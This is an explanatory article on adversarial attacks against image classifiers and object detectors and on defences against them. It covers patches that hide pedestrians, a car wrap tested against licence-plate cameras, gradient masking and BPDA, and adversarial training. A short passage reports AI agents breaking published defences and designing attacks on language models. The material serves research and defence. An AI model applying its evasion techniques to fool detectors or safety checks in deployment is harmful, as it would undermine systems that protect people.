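The background changes every time, so a pattern that works only next to certain objects raises the average score for "toaster" only a little. After many rounds, the pattern raises that score almost anywhere.

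Brown and colleagues tested each patch size on 400 random ImageNet photographs. A patch optimized on four networks also worked on a fifth that they had left out, though it had to be much larger than a patch made to attack one known image. Pasting in a photograph of a real toaster worked far less well than any of the optimized patches. The researchers could also make the patch look like a tie-dyed peace sign and keep much of its effect. They advised keeping the printed patch within 20 degrees of upright, and it fooled a phone app with an unknown model only when it filled a large part of the picture.

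They believe the patch works because ImageNet photographs often contain several objects but have only one correct label. A network trained on them learns to pick out the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent than anything real. They did not test this, but the arithmetic of a common network design supports it. ResNet-50, one of the networks they attacked, in effect computes a score for each class in each cell of a 7×7 grid and then averages over the 49 cells. If "banana" leads "toaster" by 5 points in every cell and a patch then covers four cells, or 8 percent of the image, the remaining 45 cells give "banana" a total lead of 225. "Toaster" still wins if it leads by more than 56.25 in each of the four. Ordinary photographs may never produce such a lead, but the network does not limit it, and the optimization searches for patterns that make it as large as possible. For this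 reason, some later defenses mask part of the image or cap the influence of each region.

### Hiding every box, or adding one

Brown and colleagues expected detectors to be less vulnerable than classifiers because a detector gives each object its own box. They thought a detector would put a toaster box around a toaster patch and still detect the other objects correctly. This is reasonable for a patch optimized against a classifier, but an attacker can optimize a patch for a different objective.

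DPatch, from 2018, is an early patch attack on object detectors. The attacker computes the detector's training loss as if the patch were the only object in the image, then changes the patch to reduce that loss. The loss is low only when the detector draws a box on the patch and nowhere else, so the attack makes the detector report the patch as an object and miss the real ones. The patch can affect distant objects because a box's score depends on a large area of the image around the box.

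Researchers usually report such results as mean average precision, or mAP. For each class of object, average precision combines how many real objects the detector finds with how many of its boxes are false, over all score thresholds, and mAP is the mean over classes. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) lists published results for the main patch attacks. It reports that a DPatch of 40×40 pixels reduced mAP on a standard photo collection from 65.7 percent to zero, though only in digital images.

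A pure hiding attack has to deal with duplicate boxes. The original YOLO predicts 98 boxes per image, and several may fit the same person. If a patch lowers only the best box's score, non-maximum suppression keeps the second-best box instead, and the detector still reports a person. The attacker therefore has to push down every candidate. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, write the main part of this objective as

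minimize over p: E_x [ mean of cₙ over all boxes n labeled "person" with cₙ > τ ]

where cₙ is the confidence of box n and τ is a threshold. The threshold matters more than it may seem to. Suppose that four boxes on one person have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.55. A patch that brings them to 0.7, 0, 0 and 0 lowers the plain average to 0.175, which looks like success, but the detector still finds the person. With a threshold of 0.25, only the surviving box counts. The average is then 0.7, and the optimization keeps working on it.

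Yan and colleagues add a term that moves the boxes away from the person and another meant to make non-maximum suppression delete more boxes. The reasoning behind the second term is doubtful. It penalizes overlap between confident boxes, so reducing it spreads them apart, and boxes that overlap less are more likely to survive. Non-maximum suppression also always keeps the top box, so it can't hide a person by itself. The second term also contains the product of the two boxes' confidences, which more likely explains why the attack weakened when they removed the term.

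Thys and colleagues published the best-known hiding patch in 2019. It is a printed square, 40 centimeters on a side, that a person holds in front of the body. According to MohajerAnsari and colleagues, it has to cover the torso, and it cut YOLOv2's average precision for people from 100 to 25.5 percent. The starting value is 100 because researchers in this area treat the detector's output on unaltered pictures as correct. False boxes and poorly placed ones also lower average precision, so 25.5 percent doesn't mean that the detector missed three people in four.

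Unlike cardboard, a shirt folds and stretches as the wearer moves, so designers of adversarial T-shirts added simulated wrinkles to the random transformations. They made the wrinkles with thin-plate splines, which move a few points of the pattern and bend the rest smoothly between them. Later designers covered whole garments with adversarial patterns, using three-dimensional models of a clothed person to compute how the fabric would look from many sides.

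Patches that look like ordinary clothing are generally less effective. Yan and colleagues retested a method that uses an image generator to produce natural-looking patterns. These patterns left YOLOv3 with 35 percent mAP, while the undisguised patch by Thys and colleagues left it with 14 percent.

### Several regions at once

The attacks described so far use one patch to push a model toward one result. An attacker can also alter several parts of a scene, and the effect depends on whether the changes support the same label, support different labels, or alter several objects so that they still fit together.

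Several patches together can change a label that none of them could change alone. Suppose the 49-cell classifier again has "banana" ahead by 5 points in every cell, and each sticker covers one cell and gives "toaster" a lead of 100 there. With one sticker, "banana" still leads by an average of 2.9 points across the grid. With two, it leads by 0.7, and with three, "toaster" leads by 1.4. Testing the stickers one at a time would miss this combined effect. A defense that blanks out one region at a time would defeat three stickers, because "banana" wins again once one is removed. It would fail against four, because any three are enough to make "toaster" win.

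These stickers are copies of one pattern, and each adds a fixed amount. Eykholt and colleagues instead optimized their stop-sign stickers together, as one pattern with gaps. Parts of such a pattern may have little effect when separated.

Different regions of an image can support different labels. Suppose one sticker pushes the model toward "toaster", another pushes it toward "ostrich", and the banana is still on the table. The raw scores for the three labels are 3, 2 and 1, respectively. The model's answer depends on how it converts these scores. A one-label classifier uses the softmax function, which divides e^z for each class, where z is the raw score, by the sum of e^z over all classes, so the probabilities add up to 100 percent. A multi-label classifier usually applies the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−z) to each score separately and reports every class above 50 percent.

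| Class | Raw score | One-label probability | Multi-label probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 3 | 67% | 95% |
| Ostrich | 2 | 24% | 88% |
| Banana | 1 | 9% | 73% |

The one-label classifier reports "toaster" and drops the other two labels, although one of them is correct. Its 67 percent confidence looks like mild uncertainty about a single object, and the next module can't recover the fact that three regions supported three labels. The answer is also unstable, because if the camera moves toward the second sticker and the score for "ostrich" rises by 2, the label changes to "ostrich" with 71 percent confidence. Two stickers with different targets can therefore weaken each other, and an attacker who needs one particular label does better with two copies of the same sticker.

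The multi-label classifier reports all three. To hide the banana, the attacker has to bring its score below zero, and raising other scores doesn't help. Aich, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks*, tried to change every label at once with faint changes to the whole image. They train a network that produces the change for any new photograph in one pass. Training compares the features that a substitute classifier computes at each location, and pushes those on a person's head, for example, away from their original values and toward those found elsewhere in the picture, such as on a bicycle tire. The attacker doesn't need to outline the objects first. In their example, "person" and "bike" might become "car" and "dog", and the objective doesn't require the new labels to make sense together.

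A detector can separate contradictory evidence by location, with one box for the toaster sticker and another for the banana. Two labels for the same place are harder to handle. If a sign gets a "stop sign" box with a score of 0.7 and a "speed limit" box with a score of 0.6, the outcome depends on a setting in non-maximum suppression. Many detectors compare boxes only within a class, so both boxes survive and the tracker or planner has to resolve the conflict. If the detector compares boxes across classes, it deletes the "speed limit" box, and later modules receive no record of the conflict. Keeping both boxes passes on more information, but this helps only if a later module can use it. The same choice arises when two sensors give conflicting readings, or when text in an image contradicts what the image shows.

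Some objects often appear together, such as tables and chairs, while others rarely do, such as tigers and chairs. A system can use this to detect attacks, but an attacker can evade the check by changing several objects so that their labels fit together. Suppose a system raises an alarm for any pair of objects found together in fewer than 1 percent of its training images. An attacker changes "stop sign" to "speed limit" at an intersection but leaves the crosswalk. If speed limit signs and crosswalks appear together in 0.3 percent of those images, the system raises an alarm. If the attacker also makes the crosswalk disappear, the remaining labels fit an ordinary stretch of road, and the scene passes the check.

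Researchers at UC Riverside developed attacks of this kind, using the stop sign and its crosswalk as their example. Their method learns a graph of which objects tend to occur together, uses it to decide which other objects in the scene to change, and alters them all consistently. In 2022 they extended it to attackers who never query the target system, since every query gives the defender a chance to notice the attack.

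Salman Asif, a member of the group, said that successful transfer attacks require changing the scene as a whole. That seems too strong for ordinary detectors, because the pedestrian patches by Yan and colleagues transfer between detectors without changing the background. His argument is convincing for systems that check context, but keeping the whole scene consistent requires more access. An attacker can change a sign with a sticker, but usually needs control of the image itself to make a painted crosswalk disappear. In UC Riverside's own scenario, malware alters the camera data inside the car. A context check may therefore do little against an attacker with that access but still help against one who can only print things.

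### Patches in 2026

Most recent attacks use patches meant to work on detectors the attacker doesn't have. Yan and colleagues built patches on each of eight detectors, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9 and the two-stage Faster R-CNN, and tested each patch on all eight. On a set of pedestrian photographs, patches lowered the mAP of the detector they were built on to between 1 and 28 percent. Transfer to other detectors was common but uneven, with mAP falling to between 0.1 and 44 percent across those photographs and a second set.

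Progress since 2019 looks smaller in their own comparison than in these numbers. Their patch reduced YOLOv5's mAP to 6 percent, while the patch by Thys and colleagues reduced it to 13 percent. For YOLOv4, the figures were 18.9 and 19.7 percent.

They also printed patches 24 centimeters wide and had volunteers wear them at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 meters, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The patches worked best at 1 to 1.5 meters. Those distances are relevant to a camera in a doorway, but the car described earlier needs 15 meters to brake from 30 miles per hour, and from there the patch looks only a tenth as wide as it does at 1.5 meters.

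For driving, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimized one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together and tested it on those two and on a third detector, SSD. They included a control that many patch studies leave out, which was to paste plain squares over the objects. A square hides part of an object whatever its pattern, so some of the damage has nothing to do with the attack. These are the results on MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs:

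| Patch | mAP, average of three detectors | mAP on SSD only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gray | 54% | 57% |
| Plain white | 50% | 52% |
| 2019 method (AdvPatch) | 32% | 37% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 28% | 32% |

On SSD, the optimized pattern's effect is 20 points larger than a white square's, which is solid evidence of transfer. The evidence about driving is much weaker. These tests use general photographs, and Zhu and colleagues show only example pictures, without success rates, for patches on simulated trucks and printed patches on real vehicles. Their scheme for adjusting each detector's weight during optimization made little difference, as mAP on YOLOv5 was 23.6 percent with it and 23.9 percent without it.

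MohajerAnsari and colleagues take on the harder black-box case, in which the attacker receives only the detector's boxes and scores. Their attack starts with a small random patch, tries out places to put it, and estimates from repeated queries how to change its pixels. It enlarges the patch only when progress stops. They count a success when the confidence of the picture's top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower on the plain image:

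| Detector | Success | Median share of image covered |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 90% | 0.9% |
| YOLOv5 | 78% | 8.3% |
| YOLOS (a transformer) | 59% | 8.3% |

The paper gives the median number of queries for YOLOv5 as 49 in one place and 1,079 in another. The smaller number probably counts rounds of 22 queries each, since 1,079 is 49 × 22 + 1 and the figures for Faster R-CNN fit the same pattern. Even 1,079 is about a hundredth of the 110,000 queries that the paper cites for an earlier black-box patch, but that patch worked on many images, while the paper's own patch needs a new search for each one.

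They conclude that placement is key to the attack's efficiency, but a version without their learned placement rule did slightly better on YOLOv5, at 79 percent. They also printed one patch and stuck it on a bottle. YOLOv5 labeled the original bottle "chair" from the front and "tvmonitor" from a slight angle. It still labeled two other bottles "bottle", once with a confidence of 0.81, though it drew the box in the wrong place. These four photographs show that such a patch can still work after printing, but they are too few to establish anything more.

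### How the scene changes the measured success

Many researchers estimate how well a patch would work in the real world by warping a flat picture of it and pasting it onto photographs. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, compared this shortcut with reality. They printed patches for seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each scene from different positions. They also rebuilt each scene as a three-dimensional computer model with the patch fixed to the object's surface, and rendered it from the same positions. The percentages show how often an image classifier gave the attacker's label:

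| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs | Flat overlay | Rebuilt scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 63% | 50% | 59% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30% | 58% | 32% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 60% | 0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 61% | 44% | 64% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49% | 47% | 53% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 67% | 56% | 62% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 25% | 14% | 42% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20% | 8% | 35% |
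| All | All | 45% | 52% | 46% |

The overlay's overall figure is only 6 points off because its errors partly cancel. It is too low for most frontal views and far too high for close views from the side, where the real patch almost never worked. The rebuilt scenes are much more accurate up close, but beyond 3 meters they overestimate success by about 15 points or more.

Oddly, in the row for 1 to 3 meters, the patch worked best from the steepest angles, so angle alone can't explain the failures at close range. The rows may differ because they contain different mixes of objects.

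Yuan and Zhang then used reconstructed scenes, including 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, to test patches from thousands of viewpoints. Patches optimized without random transformations had almost no effect away from the original viewpoint. Random changes in perspective, rotation and size gave most of the improvement, while blur and camera noise on their own gave hardly any. Larger patches were stronger but failed at the same kinds of distances and angles.

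For road signs, success also depended on which way the camera moved. A car passes a sign on one side, so the sign narrows in the image only when the camera moves in one direction. The two detectors tested, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, failed in different parts of the same approach. Signs in driving scenes are usually more than 3 meters away, where the rebuilt scenes were least accurate, so these results are a better guide to when a patch loses its effect than to how often it would succeed.

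### The car wrap of August 2026

On August 7, 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, security researcher Bill Swearingen tested an adversarial pattern on a whole car. He and the video channel Donut Media wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in the pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose number-plate readers are common in the United States. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that the pattern came from a system that had run about 31 million tests. Swearingen said the pattern could defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms tried, and said of the public test, "We proved it was effective." The camera still recorded the car, but the claim was that its software didn't classify the Yaris as a car.

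The fuller account in September was less favorable. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera's software was more than 90 percent confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said that the camera saves a photograph only when confidence is above 75 percent. When only the body was wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocks the driver's view.

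According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026), Flock says its system identifies vehicles by make, model, color, body style, damage, roof racks and decals as well as by their plates. This is a general product description, and neither Carscoops article quotes a reply from Flock to the test.

The demonstration involved one car, and the reports don't give the number of passes, so a success rate can't be calculated. They also don't mention a comparison with a plain wrap. Covering the windows removes a feature by which software could recognize a car, so plain vinyl might have produced part of the effect, as plain squares did for Zhu and colleagues. If the camera works as Swearingen describes, though, the attack only had to keep the first module's confidence below 75 percent, not make the plate unreadable, because below that threshold the camera saves no photograph from which to read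 the plate.

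## 2017 onward: Failed defences and adversarial training

Most early defenses against these attacks failed against attackers who knew how they worked. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work showed to be ineffective. Many of them had made adversarial examples harder to find without reducing their number.

Defensive distillation was one of the best-known failed defences. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reduced one attack's success rate from 95 percent to below 0.5 percent and shrank the gradients the attack used by a factor of 10³⁰. The training method leaves the network with very large raw scores. If the correct label leads by 500 points instead of 5, the softmax function gives the other labels a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, which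 a computer normally stores as zero. Small changes to the image don't affect that zero, so the gradient is also zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But the raw scores still have a nonzero gradient, and the 2016 attack by Carlini and Wagner, which works on those scores, succeeded against distilled networks every time.

Researchers call this gradient masking. Biggio and colleagues encountered a natural case of it in 2013, when their attack on PDF detectors stalled where the detector's score was flat.

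### How one defense broke

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, without a formal proof, to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, and published the results before the conference.

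One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each color value x, between 0 and 1, with a row of digits that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, digit k is 1 if x is greater than k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers wanted to stop the network from responding almost linearly to its input, a behavior that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

The encoding also removes the gradient. Raising 0.66 to 0.67 leaves all ten digits as they were, so the slope is zero. The attacker can still do damage, because a budget of 0.031 (about 8 out of 255) is enough to raise 0.68 to 0.71 and switch on the seventh digit. If color values are evenly spread, more than half of them lie close enough to a threshold for a change like this. The attacker only needs to know which ones to push, and in which direction:

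1. Encode the image with the real thermometer code, run the network and compute the loss.
2. Use backpropagation to find how the loss depends on each digit.
3. To get from the digits back to the color value, pretend that digit k was the smooth ramp min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1). Its slope is 1 for every digit that is already on.
4. Change the color value in the direction that raises the loss, return it to the budget if necessary, and repeat.

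Athalye and colleagues call this trick backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The ramp ignores the digit that a brighter pixel would switch on next, so individual steps can be wrong. The researchers found that the gradients are still good enough, but the attack needs more steps.

The encoded network had kept 50 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' own attack, but BPDA reduced this to zero. BPDA also cut the accuracy of a second version, which combined the encoding with training on adversarial examples, from 80 to 30 percent. The same kind of training without the encoding achieved 47 percent. The second version did worse because it had trained against an attack that was too weak.

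The other defenses broke in similar ways:

| Defense | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack | Source of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression and cropping | Over 60% for the best | 0% | Treat the step as if it changed nothing, and average over any randomness |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% | Average over many random versions |
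| PixelDefend, which moves the image toward a more probable one | 46% | 9% | Use a simple substitute on the backward pass |

The averaging method is again expectation over transformation. The designers of random resizing had considered an attack that accounts for many random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible.

All the defenses in this table are modules placed in front of an unchanged classifier. Cameras and driving software also compress, crop and resize images, for reasons unrelated to security. These results suggest that a step without a usable derivative mostly adds some computation to a white-box attack on the network behind it, rather than blocking it.

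### Attack the defense you have

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the changes still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

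Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Adversarial examples made on another network reduced its accuracy to 67 percent, whereas the designers' white-box attack had left it at 80 percent. Researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that it might not catch every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) confirmed that a defense can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients.

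A more reliable test of a defence is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. Carlini and Wagner used such attacks in 2017 to get past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in 2020. By then designers knew they should test with adaptive attacks, and several had done so, but their attacks were too weak. The incentive behind this is hard to fix, because designers who fail to break their own defence have a better result to publish.

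Athalye and colleagues also explain how to combine several attacks. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 5 out of ten, and another fools it on images 4 to 8. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50 percent, but an attacker can use whichever attack works on each image, so the robust accuracy is 20 percent.

AutoAttack, from 2020, is a standard test of robustness. It runs four attacks: two versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and a query attack that uses no gradients. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 models, uses AutoAttack to compare defences under the same budget. Its organisers think a standard test is accurate for most defences that meet certain conditions, such as giving the same output each time. They also accept adaptive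 attacks from outsiders and rank each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

MeanSparse, a step that smooths out small variations inside an already robust network, shows why they need both. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists it at 75.3 percent under AutoAttack, which would put it first. An attack using BPDA brought it down to 73.1 percent, slightly below the 73.7 percent of the same network without MeanSparse. The leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, list two more networks with MeanSparse added, and both also ended up below the originals.

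### Training on the attack

Only two of the nine defenses from 2018 held up to the claims made for them, and both train the network on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed the idea in 2014. Mądry and colleagues gave it its usual form, a problem with a minimum on the outside and a maximum on the inside:

θ* = argmin over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ [−ε, ε]ᴺ: L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem, which is to find the change δ that raises the loss L the most within the budget ε. N is the number of pixel values. The outer part chooses the parameters θ that make this worst-case loss as small as possible, on average over the training images. In practice, training repeats four steps:

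1. Draw a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Start each image at a random point inside the budget and attack the current network with several steps of projected gradient descent.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, still with the correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the parameters.
4. Update the parameters and go on to the next batch.

The third step treats the altered image as fixed, even though it depends on the parameters. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that if the attack has found the worst image, the gradient at that image is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. This justification doesn't hold when the attack is weak, which is consistent with what happened to the thermometer-encoded network.

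Each attack step in adversarial training requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, so training with seven steps takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Researchers later found faster methods. On RobustBench, one from 2020 reaches 43.2 percent robust accuracy with a small network, compared with 44.0 percent for the original method with a much larger one.

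Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. An undefended network on the same leaderboard classifies 94.8 percent of them correctly, compared with 87.1 percent for the network by Mądry and colleagues. According to the theory of non-robust features, accuracy drops because a network that learns to ignore such faint patterns has less information to use.

The protection is also strongest for the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on L∞ changes gives limited robustness under other norms. A patch exceeds the L∞ budget, so a high score at a budget of 8 is weak evidence that a model can withstand a sticker on a stop sign. To protect against stickers, designers would have to train with patches.

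The adversarial training loop also works for detectors, using the detector's loss instead of the classifier's. This loss has separate parts for the class, confidence and position of each box, and an attack that raises one part may leave another unchanged. Designers can attack each part separately and train on whichever altered image raises the total loss most. This requires several attacks per image, on images that are usually much larger than a classifier's. Defenses for detectors have also been studied less. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared ten earlier surveys of defenses, and only one covered detection.

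### Robust accuracy since 2017

RobustBench makes it possible to follow progress on CIFAR-10 at a constant L∞ budget of 8 out of 255:

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | No defense | 94.8% | 0% |
| 2017 | Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabeled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger network and extra photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
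| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images, larger network | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2024 network still ranked first in April 2026. Robust accuracy rose by 22 points between 2017 and 2020 and by another 8 points by 2024, while much of the loss in clean accuracy disappeared. But with changes that people rarely notice, an attacker can still make the best network fail on about a quarter of these tiny images, which come in only ten classes. With 100 classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.7 percent.

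Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the network at the top of the table. They also worked out how robust accuracy depends on the size of the network, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. They found that earlier record holders had used more computation than their robustness required. Their formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at around 90 percent, and that it is impractical to get far beyond their own result by scale alone.

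In a small test, people correctly labelled at most about 90 percent of the altered images. Some of the attacks had changed a 32×32-pixel picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The network fell 26 points short of a perfect score; part of that shortfall is therefore a fault of the benchmark, and the rest, about 16 points, is a real gap between the network and a person.

For ImageNet, researchers usually use half the budget, 4 out of 255. In 2018 it was still unclear whether adversarial training could work at ImageNet's scale. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reached 50.2 percent robust accuracy with a fairly small network of 28.6 million parameters. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) raised the record by 11.4 points. Its largest model has a robust accuracy of 71.0 percent and a clean accuracy of 83.9 percent.

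The model was trained on a web collection of about a billion images, which were shrunk for most of the training to save computation. It processed 5.12 billion samples at 84×84 pixels, a seventh of the pixels in the usual 224×224, and then about 45 million larger ones. Each attack during training took only two or three steps. The model keeps 70.4 percent accuracy under an L2 attack but only 46.7 percent under an L1 attack, which limits the sum of all the changes. These percentages depend on the budget chosen for each norm, but the choice of norm evidently still matters at this scale.

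### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In August 2024, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presented a defense that seemed to do as well without any adversarial training. The idea came from the small, constant movements of the human eye. The network receives four copies of each image, at resolutions from 32×32 down to 4×4, each with random noise, shifts and changes of color. It also makes predictions at several internal layers, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, earlier layers still mostly respond to a dog.

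They combine the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to stop one very confident layer from deciding the result. Suppose that three layers give these raw scores, and that an attack has fooled the third:

| | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 20 |

The plain averages are 3.7 for "dog" and 8.3 for "car", so averaging gives "car" and the attack succeeds. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, which leaves (0, −4), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest value in each column, which is zero for both here. Finally, it takes a middle value from each column, here the median, which is 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so the answer is "dog".

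Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72 percent on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. With some adversarial training added, these figures rose to about 78 and 51 percent. They also found that attacks on the network produced changes people could recognize, such as features of the target animal, and took this as a further sign of robustness.

Fort presents vision robustness as a small version of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values. In both cases, people try to teach a machine something they can do but can't write down, such as recognizing a cat or judging what is good. Training on examples makes the machine agree with people in almost all ordinary cases. The remaining failures can be so rare that no random test would find one, yet easy to find for someone who searches for them. Fort says adversarial training patches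 these failures one at a time, and compares it to the guardrails on chatbots that users keep getting around. Fort argues that researchers should be able to solve vision robustness on the way to alignment, because it is the easier problem and has settled benchmarks. Fort also quotes Carlini, who told AI safety researchers in 2024 that his own field had "got nowhere" after writing over 9,000 papers in ten years.

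The comparison is useful as a warning about testing but less so as a research plan, because a perturbation budget defines exactly what counts as a failure, and nobody has an equally exact definition for human values. The claim that adversarial training can't scale to larger images and more classes also looks too strong after the ImageNet results of the same year.

The defense itself did not last long. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with the published code and attacked it on 100 test images from each collection, at a budget of 8 out of 255. Each row adds something to the attack in the row above, starting from projected gradient descent:

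| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 64% |
| AutoAttack | 62% | 48% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54% | 35% |
| Build the attack on a copy that averages the layers | 33% | 22% |
| Average over the random changes | 28% | 20% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11% | 14% |

CrossMax was masking the gradient. A middle value comes from one layer at a time, so the gradient contains little information about the others, and a different layer takes over as soon as the attack makes progress. In a copy of the network that averages the layers instead, every layer contributes to the gradient, and images made by attacking this copy also fooled the original. None of these techniques was new. A known check would also have given a warning. It rebuilds the end of the network so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby,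 then runs the attack. The original attack found one for only 60 percent of the images.

The first version of the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues had a bug that let the changes grow to as much as ten times the allowed size. Fort found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images to a file and check them with a separate program. The 78 percent claim remains untested because Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not release the larger, adversarially trained models behind it, but there is little reason to credit the ensemble with much of that figure. The case also counts against the idea that recognizable changes indicate robustness, since this network produced them and was still easy to fool.

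Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is the only defence to have held up without a proof. The other surviving defences come with certificates, which the next section covers.

### AI agents that break defenses

If breaking a defense now mostly requires applying known techniques carefully, software may be able to do it. Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark to test this. They searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 distinct defenses with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defenses from a course on the subject, rewritten to be easy to read.

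An AI agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and it breaks a defense if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy. The agent works in four stages, and the results from March 2025 show where the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got stuck on the 51 real defenses:

| Stage | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image | 31 |
| Make every step differentiable | 22 |
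| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make an attack with many steps work | 11 |

Old and messy code stopped the agent more often than any security idea did. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of TensorFlow. When a multi-step attack failed because of masked gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model.

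Carlini and colleagues report in the final version that by July 2025 Claude Opus 4 could break 30 percent of the real defenses. All the agents together broke 37 percent of the real defenses and 87 percent of the course exercises. They caution that a success on the benchmark isn't always a definitive break, because some implementations are simplified or poorly tuned. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then and can probably now break well over 37 percent of the real defenses.

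AI agents have also begun to invent attacks. *Claudini* (2026) reports agent-designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 published methods, and proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defense.

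## 2018 onward: Certified defences

Adversarial training remains in use because nobody has found an attack that breaks it, but this doesn't prove that no such attack exists. In 2018 several groups published classifiers with a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the output for a given image. The proof covers attacks not yet invented, and it holds even if the attacker knows the defense and all the model's parameters.

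A certificate guarantees only that the model's label for one image stays the same under any change within a given budget. The label may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the label is correct and the proof succeeds. If certified accuracy is 60 percent, the model misclassifies some of the other 40 percent even without an attack. For the rest, the proof failed, and an attack may or may not exist.

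*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which always determine whether an attack exists, from conservative methods, which sometimes give no answer. At the time, exact methods could handle networks with up to about 100,000 neuron outputs, far too few for ImageNet, so most later work uses conservative methods.

### Bound propagation

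Bound propagation replaces each pixel value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then computes the range of every neuron's output, layer by layer. If two pixel values are 0.5 and 0.2 and the L∞ budget is 0.1, the first can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. A neuron that computes twice the first value minus the second then has an output between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" after the last layer is above the highest possible score for every other class, no attack within the budget can change the label.

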